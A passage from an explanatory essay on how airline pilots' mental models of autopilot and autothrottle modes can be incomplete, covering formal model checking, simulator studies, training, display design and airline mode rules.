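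The comparison includes the conspicuous display because an explanatory display could help pilots whether they lacked the knowledge, failed to recall it or missed the label. If researchers compared only the ordinary and explanatory displays, they could not tell from an improvement which of these problems the pilots had.

| Main trouble | Answer to the early question | Ordinary display | Conspicuous label | Consequence in words |
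|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Wrong | Fails, even after looking | Still fails | Succeeds |
| Inert knowledge | Right | Looks but does not act | May succeed, if the flashing works as a reminder | Succeeds |
| Missed signal | Right | Does not look, or looks without taking it in | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Poor design has no row of its own because the rows describe the operator's state. The researchers would judge it by how many pilots fail with the ordinary display but succeed with one of the others. If nearly all of them did, it would be hard to blame the pilots, even if most had answered the early question wrongly. To compare the benefit of changing the display with that of training, the researchers could also teach the rule to half of each group before the flight.

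Testing three displays, each with and without the lesson, would take six groups. With twenty pilots in each, the experiment would need 120 airline pilots, which is a lot to recruit. With groups of that size, it would probably detect an increase in success from 20% to 60%, but would usually miss one from 20% to 35%.

Researchers have already carried out parts of this plan. The 747 study combined eye tracking, a simulated flight and a test of mental models, but did not compare alternative displays. *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot’s Monitoring Performance* (2019) compared a redesigned main flight display with the traditional one in 20 participants. It found significant differences in how often and how long they looked at things, pupil size and mental demand. These measures of looking and effort do not by themselves show whether a participant could have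 predicted what the aircraft would do next.

Even the full experiment would probably underestimate how often pilots miss signals. Pilots wearing an eye tracker in a simulator know that researchers have planned something, so they are likely to watch the displays more closely than they would three hours into an ordinary flight.

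## How can gaps be found and closed beforehand?

An airline that waits for a rare situation to expose a knowledge gap may learn about it from an accident. It can look for gaps earlier by comparing the machine's rules with what operators believe about them, or by putting operators into the situation in a simulator. The comparison can reveal problems in situations that no operator has met yet. Simulator tests take more time and money, but they show how many operators have the gap.

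### Comparing two models state by state

*Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000) describes a way to compare a machine with its user's mental model. Analysts model each as a set of states, such as "climbing" or "holding altitude", and the events that change one state into another. Some events are user actions, and others happen inside the machine. The analysts then run the two models side by side and note, after each event, what the machine is doing and what the user thinks it is doing.

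The user's model of the machine fails if the machine makes a change that the model doesn't include. It also fails if the user takes the same action in what seems to be the same state and gets different results. The model is then too coarse for the user to predict what the action will do.

The autothrottle of the Boeing 737-300 is a small example. As described earlier, it has two states during the takeoff run, one below 64 knots in which it moves the thrust levers and one from 64 knots on in which it does not. Suppose a pilot's mental model has only one state, "takeoff", in which the levers stay back once he pulls them back. The table combines the two models at the moment he abandons the takeoff.

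| Airspeed | State of the autothrottle | State in the pilot's model | What he expects the levers to do | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 knots | Driving the levers | Takeoff | Stay back | Move forward again |
| 80 knots | Leaving the levers alone | Takeoff | Stay back | Stay back |

To the pilot, both rows describe the same action in the same state, but the levers behave differently. An analyst can find this gap at a desk, before a pilot encounters it while abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots.

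The display is adequate here, because its label changes at 64 knots. Degani and colleagues distinguish a poor display from a poor mental model because showing a condition doesn't help a user who doesn't know that it matters.

A trainer could close the gap by teaching the pilot about the 64-knot rule. The trainer could instead teach the pilot to disconnect the autothrottle before pulling the levers back, whatever the speed. The levers would then stay back in both rows, and the one-state model would be good enough for this task. But a pilot who doesn't know the reason for the step may be more likely to skip it when hurried.

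### An altitude that no display showed

Degani and his co-authors applied the method to the autopilot of an unnamed modern airliner. They worked out the autopilot's rules in a long series of simulator flights and took the pilot's model from the manufacturer's training manuals.

As this aircraft climbs towards the altitude set on the control panel, the autopilot switches to a capture mode and begins to level off when the height left to climb is about v²/2a, where v is the rate of climb and a is the vertical acceleration used for levelling off. If a is one-twentieth of gravity, or about 1.6 feet per second per second, capture begins about 190 feet below the target at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). At 3,000 feet per minute it begins about 780 feet below, because doubling the rate of climb quadruples the distance.

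Suppose the target is 10,000 feet, capture began at 9,220, and the aircraft has reached 9,600 when the pilot dials in a lower altitude. If he selects 9,400 feet, the autopilot will capture it, but if he selects 9,000, it will keep climbing with no altitude at which to stop. The outcome depends on whether the new altitude is above or below the point where capture began, which no cockpit display showed.

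The manuals implied that selecting any altitude below the aircraft would cancel the capture. In this example, selecting 9,000 feet would cancel it but selecting 9,400 feet would not, so even a pilot who had memorized the manuals would have had an incorrect mental model.

Degani and colleagues found a matching incident in NASA's database of confidential reports. A crew was climbing to 27,000 feet, and the autopilot had already entered capture mode, when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer dialled in the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute, too slowly for either pilot to notice, and no alert sounded. The crew discovered the problem at 28,500 feet, when the controller asked for their altitude. At that rate, the last 1,500 feet would have taken five minutes.

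The incident confirms what the autopilot does, but a careful reader of the manuals would have expected that behavior. The incident is therefore better evidence of weak feedback, or of pilots not recalling what they had read, than of the error in the manuals.

### Searching every sequence of events

Analysts can compare two or three states by hand, but an autopilot has far more. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, proposed having a computer do the comparison. In model checking, a program checks every sequence of events that a model allows and reports any in which the machine behaves differently from the operator's mental model of it.

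Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000) tried this on the Airbus A320 in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*. An A320 pilot can tell the autopilot to descend at a chosen vertical speed. If the aircraft then gets too fast, a protection switches the autopilot to an "open" mode, which gives priority to airspeed. This mode is open descent if the altitude set on the panel is below the aircraft and open climb if it is above.

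Normally this works well, but suppose a controller has kept an aircraft level for part of its final approach, leaving it too high. The crew selects a steep descent and sets the panel to the altitude they would climb to if they abandoned the landing, which is above them. They then extend the flaps a little early. This lowers the maximum permitted speed, so the aircraft is suddenly too fast. The protection engages open climb, and the aircraft starts to climb when the crew most wants it to descend.

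This happened several times in airline service. Airbus responded by offering a different protection, in which the autopilot stays in the same mode and reduces the rate of descent enough to keep the speed within limits. It made this protection standard on the A330 and A340.

Crow and her co-authors described the original logic with about ten rules and six variables, such as the active mode and whether the flaps were out. They added the requirement that a descending aircraft must never switch to open climb. The program found a sequence that broke this requirement. When they replaced the old protection with the new one, the program found no such sequence.

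They also gave the program a simplified version of the pilot's model. They left the change to open climb out of this model, following Javaux's theory that people forget rare conditions. The program reported the same sequence, this time as a mismatch between the pilot's model and the autopilot.

Already knowing about this surprise made it much easier to choose the right six variables. Designers of a new aircraft wouldn't have that help, and they can't include every variable. Six variables with four possible values each have 4,096 combinations, but thirty such variables have more than a billion billion.

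The search also covers only written requirements. With the new protection, an aircraft may descend more slowly than its pilot has asked, which could surprise a crew trying to lose height quickly. The program would not report this, because the requirement concerned only open climb. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) later combined the search with simulations of pilots and automation, again to find surprises early in design.

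### Whose mental model?

All these comparisons need a description of what the user believes, which analysts usually have to assume. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, consider this a serious limit. Pilots' beliefs differ, and an analyst who guesses wrong may identify gaps that no pilot has and miss some that many pilots share.

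Rushby suggested taking the mental model from training materials or from human factors experts. He also argued that most reported surprises don't depend on one operator's unusual belief, because the automation behaves in ways that no plausible mental model would predict. His argument is convincing where the training material is wrong or incomplete, since everyone who learns from it is at risk. It is less convincing for the 64-knot rule, which is simple enough to learn.

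Tests of real operators can also reveal beliefs to include in the analysis. Six of the twenty pilots in the 737-300 experiment thought that pressing the approach button a second time would release the mode. An analyst could put that belief into the pilot's model and search for every situation in which it leads to trouble.

Another possibility is to identify the minimum an operator needs to know to work safely. Crow and colleagues call this a "minimal safe mental model" and describe a study that Javaux was carrying out for Airbus. Seven instructors and test pilots considered 268 possible mode changes on the A340. They rated each condition for a change from 1 to 4 by how dangerous it would be for a pilot not to know it.

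For instance, pilots can engage both autopilots together only if several conditions hold. The experts rated having the approach mode engaged or armed at 4, having an airspeed within limits at 3, and keeping the bank angle below 40 degrees at only 1.5. With a cut-off of 2.5, a trainer would teach the first two conditions and leave out the one about bank angle.

Shortened models could spare pilots a great deal of learning, but the experts agreed about some changes and differed widely about others. They also judged danger partly by remembering incidents, so they could easily overlook a condition that had not yet caused one. One proposal was to check the models by computer, to see whether a pilot who knew only the conditions in them could end up in danger.

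Pizziol and his co-authors tried to avoid the problem by assuming that the pilot knows all the rules but may miss a change that the automation makes by itself. They searched for changes that, if missed, would leave the pilot mistaken about what the automation was doing. They designed an autopilot, found three such changes in it, and tested them on ten light-aircraft pilots in a simulator.

The pilots knew what the experiment was about. They took a 20-minute lesson on the autopilot, had to recall its logic correctly at least twice, and practised for an hour, including the abnormal situations. The test flight followed immediately.

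| What the automation did | Pilots who faced it | Pilots who noticed | Pilots who dealt with it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed to avoid excessive speed when the pilot wanted to level off below another aircraft | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnected after a brief overspeed, just below the target altitude | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off when the pilot wanted to descend | 9 | 8 | 1 |

These counts come from the pilot-by-pilot results. The paper's abstract says that eight pilots, not seven, missed the unwanted climb.

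That climb came shortly after takeoff, when the pilots were busy entering instructions from the controller. They were about to reach their target altitude, so they were watching the altimeter when the autopilot disconnected. In the unwanted level-off, two rules applied at once. Under one, the autopilot would have climbed to lose speed, but the target altitude was below the aircraft, so it flew level. Only one pilot said he had understood this. The others thought the autopilot had failed, although they had explained its rules correctly about an hour earlier.

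Pizziol and colleagues took the results as support for their method, and it did pick out changes that caused trouble. But they did not test any changes the method had classified as harmless, so we can't tell how well it separates dangerous changes from safe ones. They also acknowledge that it may miss some conflicts, and that all the pilots met the three situations in the same order. The experiment is perhaps more useful as a warning about training, because if pilots can miss a change an hour after learning about it, they are unlikely to do better after five years.

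### Testing people without warning

The 737-300 experiment used probes based on surprises pilots had reported. This is a sensible start, but such probes can't reveal a gap that has never surprised anyone. Comparing models could suggest more probes, such as dialling in a lower altitude during a capture.

How an instructor presents a probe also matters. The checks that pilots must pass to keep flying an aircraft type have to use standardised scenarios, and airlines often make the training for them just as predictable. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail practises responding to the failure, but not noticing or identifying it.

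In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams gave pilots abnormal events unexpectedly and in a different form from routine training. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, summarising that study in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (2026), write that pilots could have difficulty and that their responses varied greatly. This suggests that skills memorised in training don't carry over well to a real surprise. For an airline, a good result in a predictable check is therefore weak evidence that a pilot will recognise the same problem on an ordinary flight.

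Varied and unpredictable practice seems to help. In a simulator comparison, pilots who had trained this way applied what they had learned to an unexpected situation better than pilots whose training had been predictable. The groups did not differ significantly on the control tests, so there was no sign that the variety had harmed routine performance. They also did not differ significantly in how surprised they were, so the benefit apparently did not come from being less surprised.

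Woltjer and his co-authors analysed two simulator experiments, first published in 2016 and 2018, with twelve Boeing 747 crews and ten Airbus A330 crews. The 747 crews had to break off a landing in shifting wind. Then the autopilot stopped following the heading they had set, and a bird strike destroyed one engine and damaged two more. The crews still using the autopilot discovered the heading failure fairly quickly. Crews varied much more in how they responded to the engine damage. Industry experts had listed seven things they wanted a crew to do. Two crews did only two of them, and another did five.

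The A330 crews had an overheating engine and then a lightning strike, after which their automatic thrust control worked only in certain modes. No manual described this fault, because the experimenters had invented it. The test therefore showed how the crews coped with a knowledge gap that everyone was bound to have, not whether they had learned the system properly.

The crews with higher ratings gathered information early about the weather and other airports, and decided sooner where to land. Others got stuck on immediate tasks, such as managing the engines, and were then surprised again by the bad weather at Amsterdam. The ratings exaggerate this difference somewhat, because one of the six items on the experts' list was to avoid landing at Amsterdam.

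Woltjer and colleagues recommend including more unexpected events in training, especially combinations of failures and situations that fit either no procedure or more than one. They based this recommendation on how crews behaved and did not test whether such training improves crews' performance.

An airline that wants to find gaps also has to decide which situations to test each pilot on. Suppose the imaginary airline of 1,000 pilots has a list of 100 rare situations, and a training session has room for four. If every pilot gets the same four, the airline learns nothing about the other 96. If it draws four at random for each pilot, about 40 pilots will meet each situation. If one pilot in ten has a particular gap, and the test always exposes it, the chance that all 40 pass is about 1.5%. Once one pilot fails, the airline can teach all 1,000 about the gap. Random draws also make it harder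 for pilots to warn one another what is coming.

The instructor could find out whether a gap was hidden by asking the pilot, straight after the event, what the automation did and how sure he is of his answer. A pilot who confidently gives a wrong answer has a hidden gap, even if he handled the aircraft well. But pilots will answer candidly only if they can't lose their jobs over what they say, so the airline would have to keep these sessions separate from its formal checks.

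### Breaking software on purpose

Engineers who run large software systems face a similar problem, and the 2017 STELLA report describes how incomplete their mental models of those systems can be. Unlike an airline with passengers on board, they can cause a fault in the real system. In fault injection, engineers write down what they expect to happen if a server is switched off or a connection slows down, then deliberately cause that fault. If the system does something else, at least one of their beliefs about it was wrong.

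Operators can deliberately cause a rare fault at a quiet hour, limit it to a small share of users, and stop if it goes badly. This makes a rare situation common and lets them check an explicit prediction against the result. However, some users may suffer from a fault that might never have occurred otherwise. In a hospital, that risk would usually be unacceptable, and operators would have to use a simulator or a disconnected device instead.

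Finding surprises shows that these exercises expose gaps, but not that they reduce failures. To test whether they do, a company would have to compare similar services with and without fault injection. Serious failures are rare, so the comparison would have to run long enough to count them. The company would also have to count the failures that the exercises caused.

### Teaching the structure of the system

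Sarter and Woods found that training on the 737-300 consisted mostly of recipes for particular tasks. They recommended also teaching how the parts of the system work together, so that pilots could reason about situations for which they had no recipe.

One structural fact can replace several separate rules. If a pilot knows that the altitude set on the mode control panel limits what the other modes can do, he can work out why neither vertical navigation nor the approach mode starts a planned descent when he has forgotten to set a lower altitude. A pilot who knows only the procedures has to remember to set the altitude separately for each mode, for what seem to be different reasons.

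But a general principle can also mislead. In the autopilot that Degani and his colleagues studied, an aircraft in vertical speed mode will fly away from the altitude on the panel without limit. A pilot who has learned that the panel always limits the aircraft will be sure that it does so in this mode too, and will be wrong. Trainers therefore also have to teach the exceptions, which pilots are most likely to forget.

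Explanation alone is probably not enough, as the experiment with 45 Dutch pilots suggested. Pizziol's pilots could recite the rules but were confused when two of them applied together. Sarter and Woods had similarly concluded that pilots need to practise using their knowledge in the circumstances where they will need it, including switching between modes.

Practicing rare situations takes simulator time. If 1,000 pilots each trained for an extra hour a year, in pairs, they would use 500 simulator hours. The training would also take up instructors' time and keep pilots from flights they would otherwise have made. A lecture or a bulletin costs much less, but may leave pilots with knowledge that they can recall when asked but don't apply when they need it.

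### Learning after qualification

Some gaps are hard to close in initial training because pilots have too much else to learn. Sarter and Woods wanted airlines to keep teaching pilots about the automation after they qualified, with time to try features that they seldom use or can't safely try with passengers on board. They also wanted pilots to be able to follow up on surprises that they or their colleagues had encountered.

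If one pilot recognises and reports a rare surprise and the others practise it, they don't have to wait to encounter it themselves.

No programme can cover everything, though. With two sessions a year and four situations in each, a pilot would need 12.5 years to work through the list of 100, and by then would have forgotten much of what came first. The airline has to choose, and it would do better to start with situations that leave little time to think and that many pilots failed in the random tests. Choosing by frequency would mostly teach what pilots learn anyway on ordinary flights.

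### Displays that show what will happen next

A better display can help on every flight, even with knowledge gaps that nobody has found. If a pilot expects the aircraft to level off but the display shows "will not level off", he learns that his expectation is wrong before the aircraft does anything dangerous.

Degani and colleagues outlined a way to work out the minimum that a display must show. Their example is an imaginary machine with four states and three buttons, whose user must never let it enter state 4. One button is always safe. Of the other two, A and B, only B is safe in state 1, and only A is safe in states 2 and 3. A display that shows only that the machine is in a safe state is inadequate, because the user can't tell which button to avoid. But the user doesn't need to distinguish state 2 from state 3, so a display with two indications is enough to keep the machine out of state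 4. Showing every state would only add to what the user has to read.

By the same reasoning, the crew that climbed through 27,000 feet needed to know whether the aircraft was going to level off, not the altitude at which capture had begun. Pizziol and colleagues similarly suggest that the display could have shown their pilots that the unwanted level-off occurred because the speed was too high and the selected vertical speed was inconsistent with the correction.

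A display designed in this way helps only with the questions its designers anticipated. If it shows whether the aircraft will level off, it doesn't necessarily show whether anything is controlling the speed, which the Asiana crew needed to know. Each further question needs another message, and the pilot has to find the important one among them. A forecast can also be wrong if the wind changes or the pilot presses another button. Manufacturers have to test and certify the new display and install it in aircraft already in service, and pilots who switch between old and new versions have to remember which messages each one shows.

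### Removing modes and transitions

If designers remove a mode, nobody has to learn it or the changes into and out of it. A system with 20 modes has 380 possible changes from one mode to another (20 × 19), and a system with 16 has 240. Cutting a fifth of the modes therefore removes over a third of the possible changes, although many of these can never occur in a real autopilot.

Designers can also keep the modes and remove a troublesome change between them, as Airbus did with the switch to open climb. For a gap of this kind, removing the change is more reliable than training because it also protects pilots who missed the course or have forgotten it.

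But most modes exist because somebody needs them. Without vertical navigation, pilots would manage more of each descent themselves, and they might burn more fuel and make more calculation mistakes. Some automatic changes are also unavoidable. Pizziol and colleagues point out that an autopilot has to disconnect when the aircraft goes beyond the autopilot's operating limits.

A design change can also create new gaps while old and new versions are both in service. Airbus offered the new speed protection to existing A320 customers as an option, so two A320s could respond differently to the same mistake. An experienced pilot might then rely on knowledge that was correct for one A320 but wrong for the one being flown.

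### Airline rules about which modes to use

An airline can't redesign an autopilot, but it can tell its pilots which modes to use. Such a rule costs little, takes effect quickly, and makes it easier for two pilots to check each other. It also keeps pilots from using modes the airline knows are confusing.

The disadvantage is that pilots learn less about the modes they avoid. In the earlier example of a situation that arises once in 2,000 flights, familiar methods failed half the time, and 37% of pilots still had the gap after 20 years. If the airline introduces a rule under which the approved methods fail only one time in ten, failures drop from one in 4,000 flights to one in 20,000. But pilots have fewer chances to learn from them, so 82% still have the gap after 20 years.

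In a million flights by these veterans, pilots with the gap would face about 92 failures without the rule and about 41 with it. The rule is still worth having, but it only roughly halves these events, while the airline might expect a fivefold reduction. The benefit would be smaller still if the remaining failures were the most difficult ones.

A rule against using a mode also can't stop the automation from selecting it. If an airline told its 737-300 pilots never to select level change, the automation could still switch to it from vertical speed mode as a protection when the aircraft was losing speed. The pilots would then be in a mode they had never used. An airline that restricts modes in service therefore needs to let its pilots practise them in the simulator, starting with those the automation can select by itself.
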